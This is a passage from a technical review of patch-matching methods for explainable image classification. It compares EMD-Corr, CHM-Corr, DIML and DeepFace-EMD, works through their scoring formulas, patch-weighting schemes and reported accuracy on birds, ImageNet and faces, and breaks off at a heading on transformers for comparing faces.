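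For the 100 best candidates from the whole-image search, DIML adds the patch similarity to the whole-image similarity and sorts by the total. It merges the 7 by 7 grid into 4 by 4 to save time, which cuts the patch pairs from 2,401 to 256. On embeddings trained with one standard method and not retrained for DIML, it raised the share of queries whose top result had the right class from 62.47% to 65.16% on CUB, from 72.18% to 76.65% on a dataset of cars, and from 78.39% to 79.26% on a dataset of products from online shops. The full 7 by 7 grid would have added another 0.3 to 0.4 points.

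According to the supplement to *Towards Interpretable Deep Metric Learning with Structural Matching*, these gains in the top result were the same with a shortlist of 10 candidates as with 500. Adding the whole-image similarity probably contributed, because an image far down the first ranking starts with a low score that good patch matches can rarely make up for.

Phan and Nguyen developed DeepFace-EMD at about the same time as DIML and tested it on faces that were cropped, masked or behind sunglasses. Cropped, aligned face photographs contain little background, so most patches carry useful information unless something covers the face. Their final score is the mixture of patch and whole-image distance described earlier:

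$$\theta = \alpha \, \theta_{\mathrm{EMD}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{\mathrm{cosine}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

On ordinary faces, patch distance alone ($\alpha = 1$) ranked the right person first for 95% of queries, while the best setting reached 98.5%. On cropped faces, patch distance alone did best. Cropping changes the position and size of every feature, which can badly distort a whole-image embedding even though many patches still show recognizable parts of the face. Phan and Nguyen chose $\alpha = 0.7$ as a compromise.

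Mixing the two distances makes the ranking harder to explain. Suppose candidate A has a patch distance of 0.20 and a whole-image distance of 0.50, and candidate B has 0.25 and 0.30. A's patches match better, but its mixed distance is 0.29 and B's is 0.265. B therefore ranks higher, and a user who sees only the matched patches could not work out why.

More recently, *GECO* (2025) also uses optimal transport to train a network to find matching points. This lets the network learn from more than the few hand-marked points in each image, even when part of an object is hidden. The network processes 30 images per second and set new records on three matching benchmarks, one of which uses CUB. Embeddings like these might give EMD-Corr better patch distances, but *GECO* measures how accurately the network locates matching points, and a network can do that well without being good at distinguishing similar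 bird species.

### The EMD-Corr algorithm and its score

Nguyen and colleagues say their code is the same as that of DIML and DeepFace-EMD except for three changes. They use all 49 patches from the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50. They re-rank by patch distance alone, because mixing in the whole-image distance would obscure what each patch contributed. They also count only five pairs of patches, which keeps the explanation short enough for a person to check.

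For a query and its shortlist of 50 images, EMD-Corr does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every query patch and every patch of a shortlisted image, 2,401 distances in all.
2. It gives each patch in both images an importance weight based on its resemblance to the other image as a whole, and scales each set of weights to add up to 1.
3. It runs Sinkhorn's iteration 100 times to get the flows.
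4. It picks the five pairs of patches with the largest flows. These are the pairs it can later show to the user.
5. It computes the image's score from the distances and flows of those five pairs.
6. It repeats steps 1 to 5 for every image on the shortlist and sorts them by score before the vote.

A large flow doesn't always mean a close match. A flow can't exceed the smaller of the two patches' weights, so step 4 favors heavy patches, and a heavy patch's weight must still be transported even if the patch has no good counterpart. In the two-patch example, the third-largest flow is the one forced from the head to the background, so a screen showing the top three matches would connect the head to the background.

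The score in step 5 poses a different problem. The appendix by Nguyen and colleagues defines it as

$$d_{\mathrm{EMD}} = \sum_{(i,j) \in L} d_{ij} f_{ij}$$

where $L$ is the set of five chosen pairs, and describes it as a distance, so smaller should mean nearer. That works when the sum covers all the pairs, because the flows then add up to 1 for every image. The flows of the top five pairs can add up to a different total for each image, and a small total makes the score small even if the patches match badly.

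Suppose candidate A's top five pairs each have a flow of 0.02 and a distance of 0.6, and candidate B's each have a flow of 0.10 and a distance of 0.2. B is clearly the better match, but A's score is $5 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ and B's is $5 \times 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.10$, so A counts as nearer. Flows of 0.10 are extreme, since the average patch has a weight of about 0.02, but the order can also flip with smaller differences. Five flows of 0.02 at distance 0.5 give a score of 0.05, and five flows of 0.03 at distance 0.35 give 0.0525.

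Summing similarities would put both examples in the right order. In the first, A would score $5 \times 0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ and B would score $5 \times 0.10 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, where higher is better. DeepEMD and DIML both sum similarities, and EMD-Corr's code may do the same, since Nguyen and colleagues say it closely follows DIML's. They name the result "emd_distance" in the README of their released code, which fits the printed formula, but the README doesn't show the calculation. The formula may just be a mistake in the paper. Running the released function on two candidates like these would show whether it sums similarities.

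Counting five pairs instead of all 2,401 changed accuracy by less than half a point on ImageNet, and also on CUB with the iNaturalist embeddings. The loss should have been larger if the score often preferred bad matches, but this evidence is weak. When one class fills most of the shortlist, even a poor ordering leaves the vote unchanged, so a flawed score could go unnoticed on many photographs.

Even the sum of similarities depends on both how well the patches match and how much of the weight the top five pairs carry. Five flows of 0.02 at distance 0.1 give 0.09, while five flows of 0.05 at distance 0.5 give 0.125, so the worse matches score higher. Dividing the score by the total flow of the five pairs would remove this effect, leaving a measure of how well the displayed pairs match on average. It would also discard information, since a large total flow can mean that the images share their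 most important regions.

### Matching each patch to its nearest

A simpler method matches each query patch to the closest neighbor patch, even if several query patches share the same match. This is optimal transport without the column constraints. When neighbor patches can receive any amount of weight, the minimum-cost plan sends each query patch's whole weight to its nearest match. Naive-Bayes nearest neighbor applies this rule to whole classes. In the two-patch example, this method matches head with head and background with background, without forcing any weight between the two, at a cost of $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.13$.

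Without the column constraints, though, many query patches can match the same target patch. Suppose an ibex fills nine patches of the query, and a neighbor has only one patch that looks like an ibex, perhaps a brown rock. If all nine patches are at a distance of 0.2 from the rock, the rule gives them an average distance of 0.2, the same as it might for a neighbor with a whole ibex. With equal weights, optimal transport can match only one patch's weight to the rock, so the other eight patches must match elsewhere. If the rest of the neighbor is at a distance of 0.8, the average for the nine patches rises to 0.73.

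The same limit penalizes a photograph of a distant real ibex, which may also fill a single patch. Optimal transport therefore gives higher scores to neighbors in which the object takes up a similar share of the total weight. This helps to reject accidental matches but hurts when the right class appears at a different size. Nearest-patch matching handles size differences better but rejects fewer accidental matches. It also takes much less computation, because it needs no iterations once the patch distances are known.

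Zhang and colleagues compared the EMD with nearest-patch matching, using the same network and training procedure. The EMD scored 65.91% and nearest-patch matching 62.52% in the five-class test, and 49.66% and 47.08% with ten classes. They argue that the closest local match can be uninformative, since animals of different species may have similar eyes, while the EMD also accounts for how well the remaining parts fit.

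EMD-Corr may keep less of this advantage than DeepEMD. The column constraints still influence which pairs have the largest flows, but the score uses only the top five and omits the other 2,396 pairs, which include most of the parts that fit badly. If eight ibex patches must be matched to sky, those matches affect the ranking only if some of them are among the top five. Comparing EMD-Corr with nearest-patch matching, also limited to five pairs, would show whether solving the transport problem is worth the extra time. Nguyen and colleagues compared EMD-Corr with plain kNN and with CHM-Corr, which uses a different matching network as well as a different matching rule.

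## Matching patches with a learned correspondence network

CHM-Corr uses a separate network, Convolutional Hough Matching (CHM), to match patches. *Convolutional Hough Matching Networks* (Min and Cho, 2021) introduced CHM for semantic correspondence, the task of finding the point in one image that plays the same role as a given point in another, such as the beak tips of two different birds. The birds may differ in color, shape, pose and size, so the correct point can look less like the given one than an unrelated point does.

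Researchers train and test these networks on pairs of photographs in which people have marked matching points, called keypoints. CHM-Corr uses a version of CHM trained on PF-Pascal, which has 1,351 pairs from 20 categories, with little variation in viewpoint or size. SPair-71k, with 70,958 pairs from 18 categories, is harder because viewpoint and size vary a lot. The standard score is the percentage of keypoints predicted correctly. On SPair-71k, a prediction usually counts as correct if its distance from the marked point is within a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object. PF-Pascal uses a more lenient limit, a tenth of the longer side of the whole image.

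### Convolutional Hough Matching

The Hough transform is an old method that detects shapes by having each piece of a shape vote for where the whole might be. CHM applies this voting to matches between patches. Suppose the beak in a query has a similarity of 0.6 to the beak in a neighbor and 0.7 to a twig in the neighbor. Choosing the most similar patch would match the beak to the twig. But the patches just to the right can also be compared. In the query, that patch is an eye. It has a similarity of 0.8 to the patch beside the neighbor's beak, which is also an eye, and 0.1 to the patch beside the twig, which is sky. If the adjacent pair counts half as much as the pair itself, the beak scores $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.0$ and the twig scores $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.75$.

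CHM does this for every candidate match at once:

1. A ResNet-101, cut off before its last stage, turns each image of 240 by 240 pixels into a grid of 15 by 15 embeddings. CHM also makes a smaller and a larger copy of the grid, each resized by a factor of about 1.4, so that a small bird can match a large one.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every position and scale in one image and every position and scale in the other, and sets negative values to zero. With 15 by 15 positions and three scales per image, the table has about 456,000 entries.
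3. It gives each candidate match a new score based on the candidate matches around it.
4. For each pair of positions, it keeps the best combination of scales. It then enlarges the grids to 30 by 30 positions and repeats the voting for position alone.
5. It converts the scores for each query position into one target point.

In step 3, let $x$ be a position and scale in the query, $x'$ one in the neighbor, and $c(x, x')$ their similarity. The new score, apart from a constant, is

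$$c_{\mathrm{HM}}(x, x') = \sum_{p,\,p'} c(p, p')\; k(p - x,\; p' - x')$$

where $p$ and $p'$ range over windows of 5 by 5 positions and three scales around $x$ and $x'$. That makes 5,625 pairs, and $k$ is the weight of each pair's vote. Min and Cho make the weight depend only on how much the two displacements differ and how far each end lies from the center of its window, which leaves 220 weights to learn. After training, the largest weights belonged to nearby pairs with similar displacements, like the two eyes in the example.

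When Min and Cho trained CHM on SPair-71k, it scored 46.3% with both rounds of voting and 21.6% with neither. Earlier Hough methods collected all the votes for an image pair in one shared map, so a background match could gain support just because it had shifted by the same amount as the object. Using that kind of voting in CHM lowered the score to 38.2%, and many of the matches were on the background.

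In the last step, CHM finds the highest-scoring target position, gives extra weight to the scores near it with a bell-shaped curve, and converts the result into shares that add up to 1. The predicted point is the average of all positions, weighted by these shares, so it falls between two adjacent positions if they score almost equally. The bell-shaped curve keeps a distant high-scoring position, such as one on the other wing, from pulling the average into the space between the wings. Training minimizes the average distance between the predicted and marked points.

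### The CHM-Corr algorithm

For a query and its shortlist of 50 images, CHM-Corr does the following:

1. It divides the query into 7 by 7 patches and takes the center of each, 49 points in all.
2. CHM finds a target point in the shortlisted image for each center. The patch around that point becomes the match.
3. It removes the query patches that do not resemble the shortlisted image as a whole, using a similarity threshold of 0.55.
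4. For each remaining pair, it computes the cosine similarity between the two ResNet-50 patch embeddings.
5. It takes the five most similar pairs and combines their similarities into the image's score.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for every image on the shortlist and sorts them by score before the vote.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the score as a sum in their main text and as an average in the appendix. Both rank the candidates in the same order as long as at least five query patches remain after step 3 for every candidate. If only three remain for one candidate, each with a similarity of 0.8, its sum is 2.4 and its average is 0.8. A candidate with five pairs at 0.6 has a higher sum (3.0) but a lower average (0.6).

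EMD-Corr measures similarity before matching patches, while CHM-Corr matches them first. EMD-Corr then keeps the five pairs with the largest flows, and CHM-Corr keeps the five most similar pairs, so a forced match between a head and some background would normally drop out of CHM-Corr's score. This also means CHM-Corr doesn't penalize missing parts. If the neighbor's head is hidden, CHM still returns a point for the query's head, but that match has low similarity, and five other pairs determine the score. CHM-Corr can also match several query patches to the same neighbor patch.

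The arrangement of the patches matters only in CHM-Corr. Shuffling a neighbor's 49 patch embeddings would not change the EMD, which depends on the embeddings and their weights but not on their positions. But CHM would lose the support of adjacent pairs and probably choose different matches.

CHM's ResNet-101, fine-tuned on PF-Pascal keypoints, picks the matches, and ResNet-50 scores them. Replacing the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 with the iNaturalist version changes the scores but not the points that CHM returns. The two networks take inputs of different sizes, and Nguyen and colleagues resize and crop each photograph separately for each network. If the two crops cover slightly different areas, the patches will not line up exactly.

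On birds, the learned matcher did worse than optimal transport. With the iNaturalist embeddings, CHM-Corr scored 83.27% on CUB, 1.71 points below EMD-Corr and 2.19 below kNN. With the ImageNet embeddings, it scored 53.65%, about a point below kNN and more than six below EMD-Corr. This may be because the five most similar pairs tend to show features that related species share, while the patch that would distinguish them has a lower similarity and is left out. But the classifiers also weight patches differently, so the matcher may not be responsible for the whole gap.

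### Choosing a matcher and its settings

Nguyen and colleagues also tried two older correspondence networks, NC-Net and ANC-Net, and chose CHM because it was the fastest and most accurate. They don't report classification results for the other two. In Min and Cho's tests, CHM scored 91.6% on PF-Pascal, ANC-Net 86.1%, and NC-Net 81.9% when trained on the same kind of keypoint labels. The gap between CHM and ANC-Net was much smaller when networks trained on PF-Pascal were tested on SPair-71k images, where CHM scored 30.1% and ANC-Net 28.7%.

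CHM comes in three variants that differ in how many voting weights they share. Nguyen and colleagues tested each with eight thresholds for removing query patches, from 0.2 to 0.8, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Variant | Voting weights | PF-Pascal keypoints, % correct | ImageNet accuracy across thresholds, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by displacement and distance from the center (used in CHM-Corr) | 275 | 91.6 | 73.78–74.52 |
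| Shared by displacement only | 60 | 90.2 | 73.76–74.28 |
| No sharing | 6,250 | 90.7 | 74.02–74.64 |

The best of the 24 combinations labeled 44 more photographs correctly than the worst, a difference of 0.88 points. It labeled only one more correctly than plain kNN, which scored 74.62% on the same photographs. The variant that was best at finding keypoints was not the best classifier. These small differences suggest that a better matcher would change few labels on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the three variants are too similar to confirm this.

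### Correspondence from current networks

Newer methods far outperform CHM on the task it was designed for. *ImCorr* (Choi, 2026) compares recent methods on SPair-71k, and the table below combines some of its scores with Min and Cho's. Many of the recent methods use DINOv2, Stable Diffusion or both. Stable Diffusion is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures, and its internal embeddings also work for matching.

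| Method | Keypoint training | SPair-71k, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CHM, as used in CHM-Corr | PF-Pascal | 30.1 |
| CHM | SPair-71k | 46.3 |
| Stable Diffusion, most similar position | none | 52.9 |
| DINOv2, most similar patch | none | 53.9 |
| DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion combined | none | 59.9 |
| GeoAware-SC (both networks) | SPair-71k | 83.2 |
| ImCorr (DINOv2) | SPair-71k | 86.2 |
| MARCO (DINOv2) | SPair-71k | 87.2 |

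DINOv2 beats CHM without keypoint training by matching each point to the most similar patch. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score 2.6 points higher than DINOv2's under a slightly different protocol. Image size explains little of the difference in accuracy, although most recent methods use much larger images than CHM's 240 pixels. *SimpleMatch* (2026) reports 84.2% on SPair-71k with 252-by-252-pixel images.

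The 30.1% probably understates how well CHM-Corr matches patches. SPair-71k pairs often differ in viewpoint and size, while the images on a shortlist already resemble the query. CHM-Corr also only has to find the right patch, and each patch is a seventh of the image wide. Because the patches are so large, it would gain little from recent progress in precise matching. ImCorr, for example, improves mainly at a tolerance of one hundredth of the object's size, where it scored 33.2% and MARCO scored 27.0%.

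Matching points that nobody marked is more relevant to CHM-Corr, whose 49 patch centers rarely coincide with keypoints. Some fall on the background, where CHM had no marked points to learn from. *MARCO* (Cuttano, Trivigno et al., 2026) found that training DINOv2 only on keypoints made it worse than the original network at matching other points. The embeddings improved around the marked eyes and noses but became less consistent across the rest of the object. MARCO avoids this by creating extra training points. It finds pairs of points in two images that are each other's best match, interpolates matches in the areas between them, and keeps those that agree with the marked keypoints. On new keypoints added to the SPair-71k images, it beat the best earlier method by 5.1 points.

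Current networks still confuse left and right. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, traced 32.0% of DINOv2's matching errors on SPair-71k and 25.9% of MARCO's to left-right swaps, such as matching a left eye to a right eye. In a separate test, Wang had each network match a part in one image to either its left or right version in another, where chance is 50%. ResNet-50 chose correctly 53.66% of the time, DINOv2 58.57% and MARCO 91.35%. Wang used an earlier layer of ResNet-50 than CHM-Corr does, but the later layer may well have the same weakness. A swapped wing should rarely change the predicted species, because both wings usually look alike, but it could confuse a user checking the matches.

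The correct patch is often among the most similar candidates but not ranked first. *Déjà Vu* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion embeddings and found that the most similar patch was correct for 64.5% of keypoints, while at least one of the 30 most similar patches was correct for 94.9%. Its method re-ranks these candidates by matching each one back to the first image and penalizing it according to how far it lands from the starting point. In one comparison on SPair-71k, this check raised the score from 67.9%, for choosing the most similar patch, to 70.1%. Re-ranking with Sinkhorn's iteration, the more complex optimal transport procedure that EMD-Corr uses, reached 69.4%. The check recovered only 7.1% of the keypoints whose correct patch was among the candidates but not ranked first.

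These studies measure how well networks locate points, and none re-ranks neighbors to label an image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues re-rank patches within one target image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) cites CHM-Corr and also matches a query to a similar image, but to explain a classifier that has already made its prediction. The system copies part labels such as "head" or "wing" from an annotated image to the query, using an older Hough method with ResNet-101 embeddings. This method works well only on visually similar images, so the system first searches for a similar annotated image, much as CHM-Corr first builds a shortlist. It labeled 84.28% of image segments correctly on average across 158 ImageNet classes.

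Keypoint scores can't show whether DINOv2 or diffusion matches would help a classifier like CHM-Corr, though someone may have tried them. A direct test would replace CHM's matches with DINOv2's most similar patches and keep ResNet-50 for the scoring. Birds with the ImageNet embeddings would be a good first test, because EMD-Corr's gain over kNN shows that the choice of matches can matter there. Using DINOv2 for the scoring too would require only one network, but any gain could then come from better embeddings instead of better matches.

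## Choosing which patches count

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr both favor patches that resemble the other photograph as a whole, on the assumption that whatever the two photographs share is probably the object. Neither method has a component that finds the bird in a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the background can't be identified from one photograph alone. In a photograph of a dog on a chair, the chair is background when the other photograph shows a dog, but it is the subject when the other photograph shows a chair.

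### Five weighting schemes

Each scheme gives query patch $i$ a raw score $a_i$ and divides it by the total, so the weights $u_i = a_i / \sum_k a_k$ sum to 1. The neighbor's patches get their weights in the same way, with the two images swapped. Here $f(G)$ is the neighbor's image embedding, the average of its patch embeddings.

Uniform weighting sets every $a_i$ to 1, so each of the 49 patches gets 1/49 of the weight, even if it is hidden. If a mask covers 20 patches, 41% of the weight goes to matches that can't be good.

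Average-pooling correlation, from DeepEMD, uses the dot product of the patch and the other image's average:

$$a_i = \max\big(0,\; \langle q_i, f(G) \rangle\big)$$

A patch scores higher when it resembles the other image and when its own feature vector has a large magnitude. Phan and Nguyen found that this scoring method gives almost no weight to patches showing masks and sunglasses.

Cross-correlation, from DIML, uses the cosine similarity, so the size of the numbers no longer matters:

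$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle q_i, f(G) \rangle}{\|q_i\|\,\|f(G)\|}\right)$$

A hidden region still gets less weight if it looks unlike the other image, but a weak network response no longer lowers its score.

Spatial correlation adds up the patch's cosine similarity to every patch of the other image:

$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \sum_{j} \frac{\langle q_i, g_j \rangle}{\|q_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)$$

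Phan and Nguyen took the idea for their weighting scheme from *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, 2019), which draws heatmaps of how much each region contributes to the similarity of two images. In Phan and Nguyen's tests, the scheme often gave high weight to masks and sunglasses.

Landmark density is specific to faces. Software predicts 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, and $a_i$ is the number of points in patch $i$. Patches just below the nose get the most weight even when something covers them, so a mask gets a large share of the total.

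The three correlation schemes differ only in which embedding lengths they use. Cross-correlation ignores the length of the query patch, and spatial correlation also ignores the lengths of the neighbor's patches. EMD-Corr uses cross-correlation, so it may share some of spatial correlation's weakness with hidden regions, though Phan and Nguyen did not test this exact version. Setting negative scores to zero has no effect in EMD-Corr because ResNet-50's last stage outputs no negative numbers, so nearly every patch keeps some weight, including patches of sky.

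### Shared sky and shared animals

Weighting patches by resemblance favors whatever two photographs have in common, which may be the background. Suppose ibex, parachute, sky and rock patches have embeddings of equal length, at right angles to one another. The query has nine ibex patches and 40 sky patches. One neighbor has nine parachute patches and 40 sky patches, and the other has nine ibex patches and 40 rock patches.

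With uniform weights, the parachute photograph is much nearer. Its sky matches perfectly, so only 9/49 of the weight travels a distance of 1 and the EMD is 0.18. For the ibex photograph, 40/49 of the weight has no match and the EMD is 0.82.

With cross-correlation, the two neighbors tie at an EMD of 0. Compared with the parachute photograph, each of the query's sky patches scores 40/41, or 0.98, and each ibex patch scores 0, so all the weight goes to the sky. Compared with the ibex photograph, each ibex patch scores 9/41, or 0.22, and each sky patch scores 0, so all the weight goes to the ibex. The scheme removes the penalty for a different background, but it counts a shared sky as much as a shared ibex.

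Limiting the score to the top five pairs can break the tie. Sinkhorn's iteration spreads the ibex weight over 81 equally good pairs, with a flow of 0.012 each, and the sky weight over 1,600 pairs, with a flow of 0.0006 each. If the score sums similarities, the ibex photograph then scores about 20 times as high.

CHM-Corr would do badly in this example because its threshold of 0.55 would discard the ibex patches, which score only 0.22 against the ibex photograph. Real embeddings are less extreme, and CHM-Corr does label the real ibex photograph correctly, but a fixed threshold is harsher on small objects. The threshold seems to matter little on ordinary photographs. In tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, every setting from 0.2 to 0.7 classified at most 13 fewer images correctly than the best setting, and only the strictest, 0.8, was clearly worse. Most of the selection probably comes from keeping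 the five most similar pairs.

### Weights on birds and everyday objects

Nguyen and colleagues compared uniform weights with cross-correlation and also tested cross-correlation without the five-pair limit. The table gives the percentage of images that each version labeled correctly.

| | ImageNet | CUB, iNaturalist embeddings | CUB, ImageNet embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, no patch matching | 74.77 | 85.46 | 54.72 |
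| EMD-Corr, uniform weights, 5 pairs | 74.47 | 79.72 | 53.47 |
| EMD-Corr, cross-correlation, 5 pairs | 74.93 | 84.98 | 60.29 |
| EMD-Corr, cross-correlation, all 2,401 pairs | 74.59 | 85.42 | 59.44 |

With uniform weights, EMD-Corr did worse than plain kNN in all three tests, so its gains over kNN depend on the weighting. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in few-shot classification, using a network not yet trained through the matching. With equal weights, the EMD chose the right class out of five 56.95% of the time, compared with 58.65% when they averaged all the patches into one embedding per image. Weighting by average-pooling correlation raised the EMD's accuracy to 61.13%. When the system compared all pairs of patches instead of solving the transport problem, the same weights raised accuracy only from 55.16% to 55.41%.

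Cross-correlation added 5.26 points on the CUB bird dataset with the iNaturalist embeddings but only 0.46 on ImageNet. One likely reason is that backgrounds, which are also plentiful in ImageNet photographs, help to identify many ImageNet classes, while two species of sparrow may sit on the same kind of branch. Another is class size. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, so at least 20 of the 50 shortlisted images must show the wrong species, and a bad re-ranking can fill all 20 voting places with them. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs, so the right class can fill the whole shortlist, in which case re-ranking can't change the label.

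The five-pair limit may also explain part of the loss on birds. With uniform weights, the five largest flows tend to belong to distinctive patches, which could show either a twig or a beak. The experiment did not include uniform weights with all 2,401 pairs. DIML, which counts every pair and also adds the whole-image similarity, depended much less on the weights. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, replacing uniform weights with cross-correlation raised the share of correct top results from 64.96% to 65.16% on CUB, from 76.02% to 76.62% on cars and from 78.53% to 79.26% on products.

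Products gained the most, probably because sellers photograph the same item from different sides. Without the whole-image similarity, matching with uniform weights did worse on products than ordinary whole-image search (77.30% against 78.39%). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to matching every part of one photograph to the other, when some parts are visible in only one.

### Weights on faces

Face photographs gave a different result. The table shows how often the right person came first in Phan and Nguyen's tests. The first two columns give results for the ArcFace network, and the last gives results for the FaceNet network on faces with masks drawn over them.

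| | Uncropped, ArcFace | Cropped, ArcFace | Masked, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image search alone | 98.48 | 87.35 | 77.63 |
| Uniform | 98.66 | 96.26 | 94.23 |
| Spatial correlation | 98.66 | 96.19 | 90.80 |
| Average-pooling correlation | 98.60 | 96.16 | 96.67 |
| Cross-correlation | 98.42 | 91.31 | not reported |
| Landmark density | 98.35 | not reported | not reported |

On cropped faces, uniform weights beat cross-correlation by almost five points. Phan and Nguyen suggest that this is because face photographs are close-ups without background noise, which leaves little for the weighting to remove.

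However, that doesn't explain why cross-correlation did so much worse than the other schemes. Unlike EMD-Corr's version, the one Phan and Nguyen tested compares patch embeddings taken before the network's last linear layer with an image embedding taken after it, so the same entry in each need not mean the same thing. DIML avoids this mismatch by passing the patches through that layer first, and EMD-Corr avoids it by using the plain average of the patches as the image embedding. Average-pooling correlation is closer to EMD-Corr's method, and it trailed uniform weights by only 0.10 points, or about 13 of the 13,233 cropped queries. It is fairer to conclude that weighting by resemblance neither helped nor hurt much on cropped faces.

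Weighting the patches helped FaceNet on masked faces. FaceNet divides a face into only nine patches, so under uniform weights each covered patch gets 11% of the total weight. With ArcFace, which uses 64 patches, all three weighting schemes reached 99.92% on the same masked faces. But when the same people wore sunglasses, ArcFace did slightly better with uniform weights (55.80%) than with average-pooling correlation (54.95%).

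### The limit of five pairs

Nguyen and colleagues chose five pairs mainly for readability. In preliminary experiments, they found that 9, 16 or 25 pairs made the picture too dense, while three gave users too little information. They give no measurements for this. They also note that five is the most common number in displays of nearest neighbors. With up to five neighbors on the screen, a user has up to 25 pairs to look at.

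The other reason given for limiting the number of pairs is that a few can capture the distinctive parts of an image, such as a bird's head. The results are mixed. Compared with using all the pairs, the limit raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.34 points, or 170 of 50,000 photographs. On CUB, it lowered accuracy by 0.44 points with the iNaturalist embeddings, or about 25 of 5,794 photographs, and raised it by 0.85 points with the ImageNet embeddings. Dropping most pairs might help when the embeddings describe birds poorly and many patches add noise, but a difference of 25 photographs could easily be chance.

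Five pairs carry little of the total weight. With uniform weights they can carry at most 5/49, about 10%, though cross-correlation allows more.

### Expert keypoints against automatic patches

CUB includes the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph, so patches that people chose can replace the automatic ones. Nguyen and colleagues did this in a variant called CHM-Corr+, which takes the query patches that contain five chosen keypoints, uses CHM to find the corresponding patches in each shortlisted image, and adds up the cosine similarities. The paper gives two versions of the keypoint list, which both include the beak, right wing, right foot and tail, but the fifth part is the neck in one and the belly in the other.

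With the iNaturalist embeddings, CHM-Corr+ scored about 81.5%, against 83.27% for CHM-Corr. Its score rose to 82.34% with ten keypoints and was 82.27% with 15. The last five keypoints probably added little because CUB's 15 parts include both eyes, both wings and both legs, and several parts of a small bird can fall in one patch. With the ImageNet embeddings and five keypoints, CHM-Corr+ scored 49.63%, four points below CHM-Corr.

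Nguyen and colleagues call this strong evidence that the automatic patches are "more important than expert-defined bird keypoints". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that CHM-Corr's procedure is somewhat more accurate than matching a fixed list of body parts. There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- Something may hide a keypoint in the query, which leaves CHM-Corr+ with fewer than five patches to compare.
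- The list may omit the mark that identifies the species. CHM-Corr+ mistook a white-necked raven for a common raven because the chosen patches missed the white feathers on its neck. (This suggests that the list with the belly was the one in use.)
- A patch around a keypoint can consist mostly of background. This happened with a ruby-throated hummingbird that CHM-Corr+ labeled as an Anna's hummingbird.
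- CHM-Corr can leave out a part that is hidden in a neighbor, but CHM-Corr+ has to count it.

The last difference could produce a gap even if the expert keypoints were the better places to look. CHM-Corr also makes errors that CHM-Corr+ avoids. For example, it mistook a pelagic cormorant for a red-faced cormorant because its five pairs did not include the face.

CHM-Corr may also gain accuracy from the background. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its patches don't always cover the bird. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always* (2024) makes the same observation and offers an interface that lets users choose the patches. Background patches can raise accuracy on CUB without showing any part of the bird, because water, for example, makes a gull more likely than a sparrow. But the embedding of a patch of sky next to a beak can also contain information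 about the beak.

A better comparison would let CHM-Corr choose its five most similar pairs for each neighbor as usual, but only from patches inside the box that CUB provides around each bird. If accuracy fell from 83.27% to the level of CHM-Corr+, the advantage of the automatically chosen patches would come from the background, whereas unchanged accuracy would rule that out.

None of these selections beat plain kNN with the iNaturalist embeddings, and the best keypoint version trailed it by about three points.

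## Learned comparators in place of a fixed matching rule

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr score matches by the cosine similarity of embeddings from a ResNet-50 trained to classify single photographs. A learned comparator takes the query and a candidate together and scores how likely they are to show the same class. Researchers train it on pairs of labeled photographs, some from the same class and some from different classes, so training can change what counts as a good match. In bird classification, a system built around a comparator beat plain kNN by about three points.

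### Cross-attention as soft matching

Most of these comparators are transformers, networks in which each patch repeatedly collects information from other patches. In self-attention, the other patches belong to the same photograph. In cross-attention, they belong to the other one. For a query patch $q_i$ and the neighbor's patches $g_1, \ldots, g_{49}$, a simple form of cross-attention computes the weights

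$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\langle K q_i, K g_j \rangle / \tau)}{\sum_{m} \exp(\langle K q_i, K g_m \rangle / \tau)}$$

where $K$ is a matrix that training adjusts and $\tau$ is a constant. The weights for each query patch add up to 1, and the patch receives the mixture $t_i = \sum_j a_{ij} V g_j$, where $V$ is a second learned matrix. A high weight $a_{ij}$ acts as a soft correspondence between the two patches.

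The attention formula matches the first row step of Sinkhorn's iteration, except that every row adds up to 1, and attention stops after that step. In the earlier two-patch example, the step sends 83% of the weight of the query's head patch to the neighbor's head patch and 17% to the neighbor's background patch. As in nearest-patch matching, many query patches can attend to the same neighbor patch, so the comparator has to learn from its training pairs when such matches are worthless.

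Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, used this formula for few-shot classification. For each class, attention covers every patch of every labeled image, so $t_i$ is a counterpart for query patch $i$ blended from several photographs. The distance to the class is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \| t_i - V q_i \|^2$$

where $n$ is the number of query patches. The distance still breaks down into one term per query patch, although no single photograph contains the blended counterpart. After training on 712 ImageNet classes, the system labeled 84.06% of photographs correctly in tests on unfamiliar bird species. A version that averaged each image into one embedding scored 71.73%. On aircraft, the scores were 79.65% and 51.63%. The patch version also used a finer grid, which may explain part of the gap.

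Doersch and colleagues also note that a network trained only on class labels tends to discard details that don't help it separate the training classes. When they searched for images similar to photographs of new classes, only 5% of the matches came from the right class, and the matches for a photograph of a knot included several Gila monsters. This fits the poor bird results with ImageNet embeddings. A fixed matching rule can't compare details missing from the embeddings, but training a comparator can also retrain the embeddings.

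Image search adopted learned comparison for its second stage soon afterwards. Tan, Yuan and Ordonez introduced Reranking Transformers in 2021. *Region-aware Image-based Human Action Retrieval with Transformers* (2024) describes them as combining whole-image and local features and learning from labeled examples how to refine a ranking, which avoids much of the computation a geometric check needs.

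### A transformer for comparing faces

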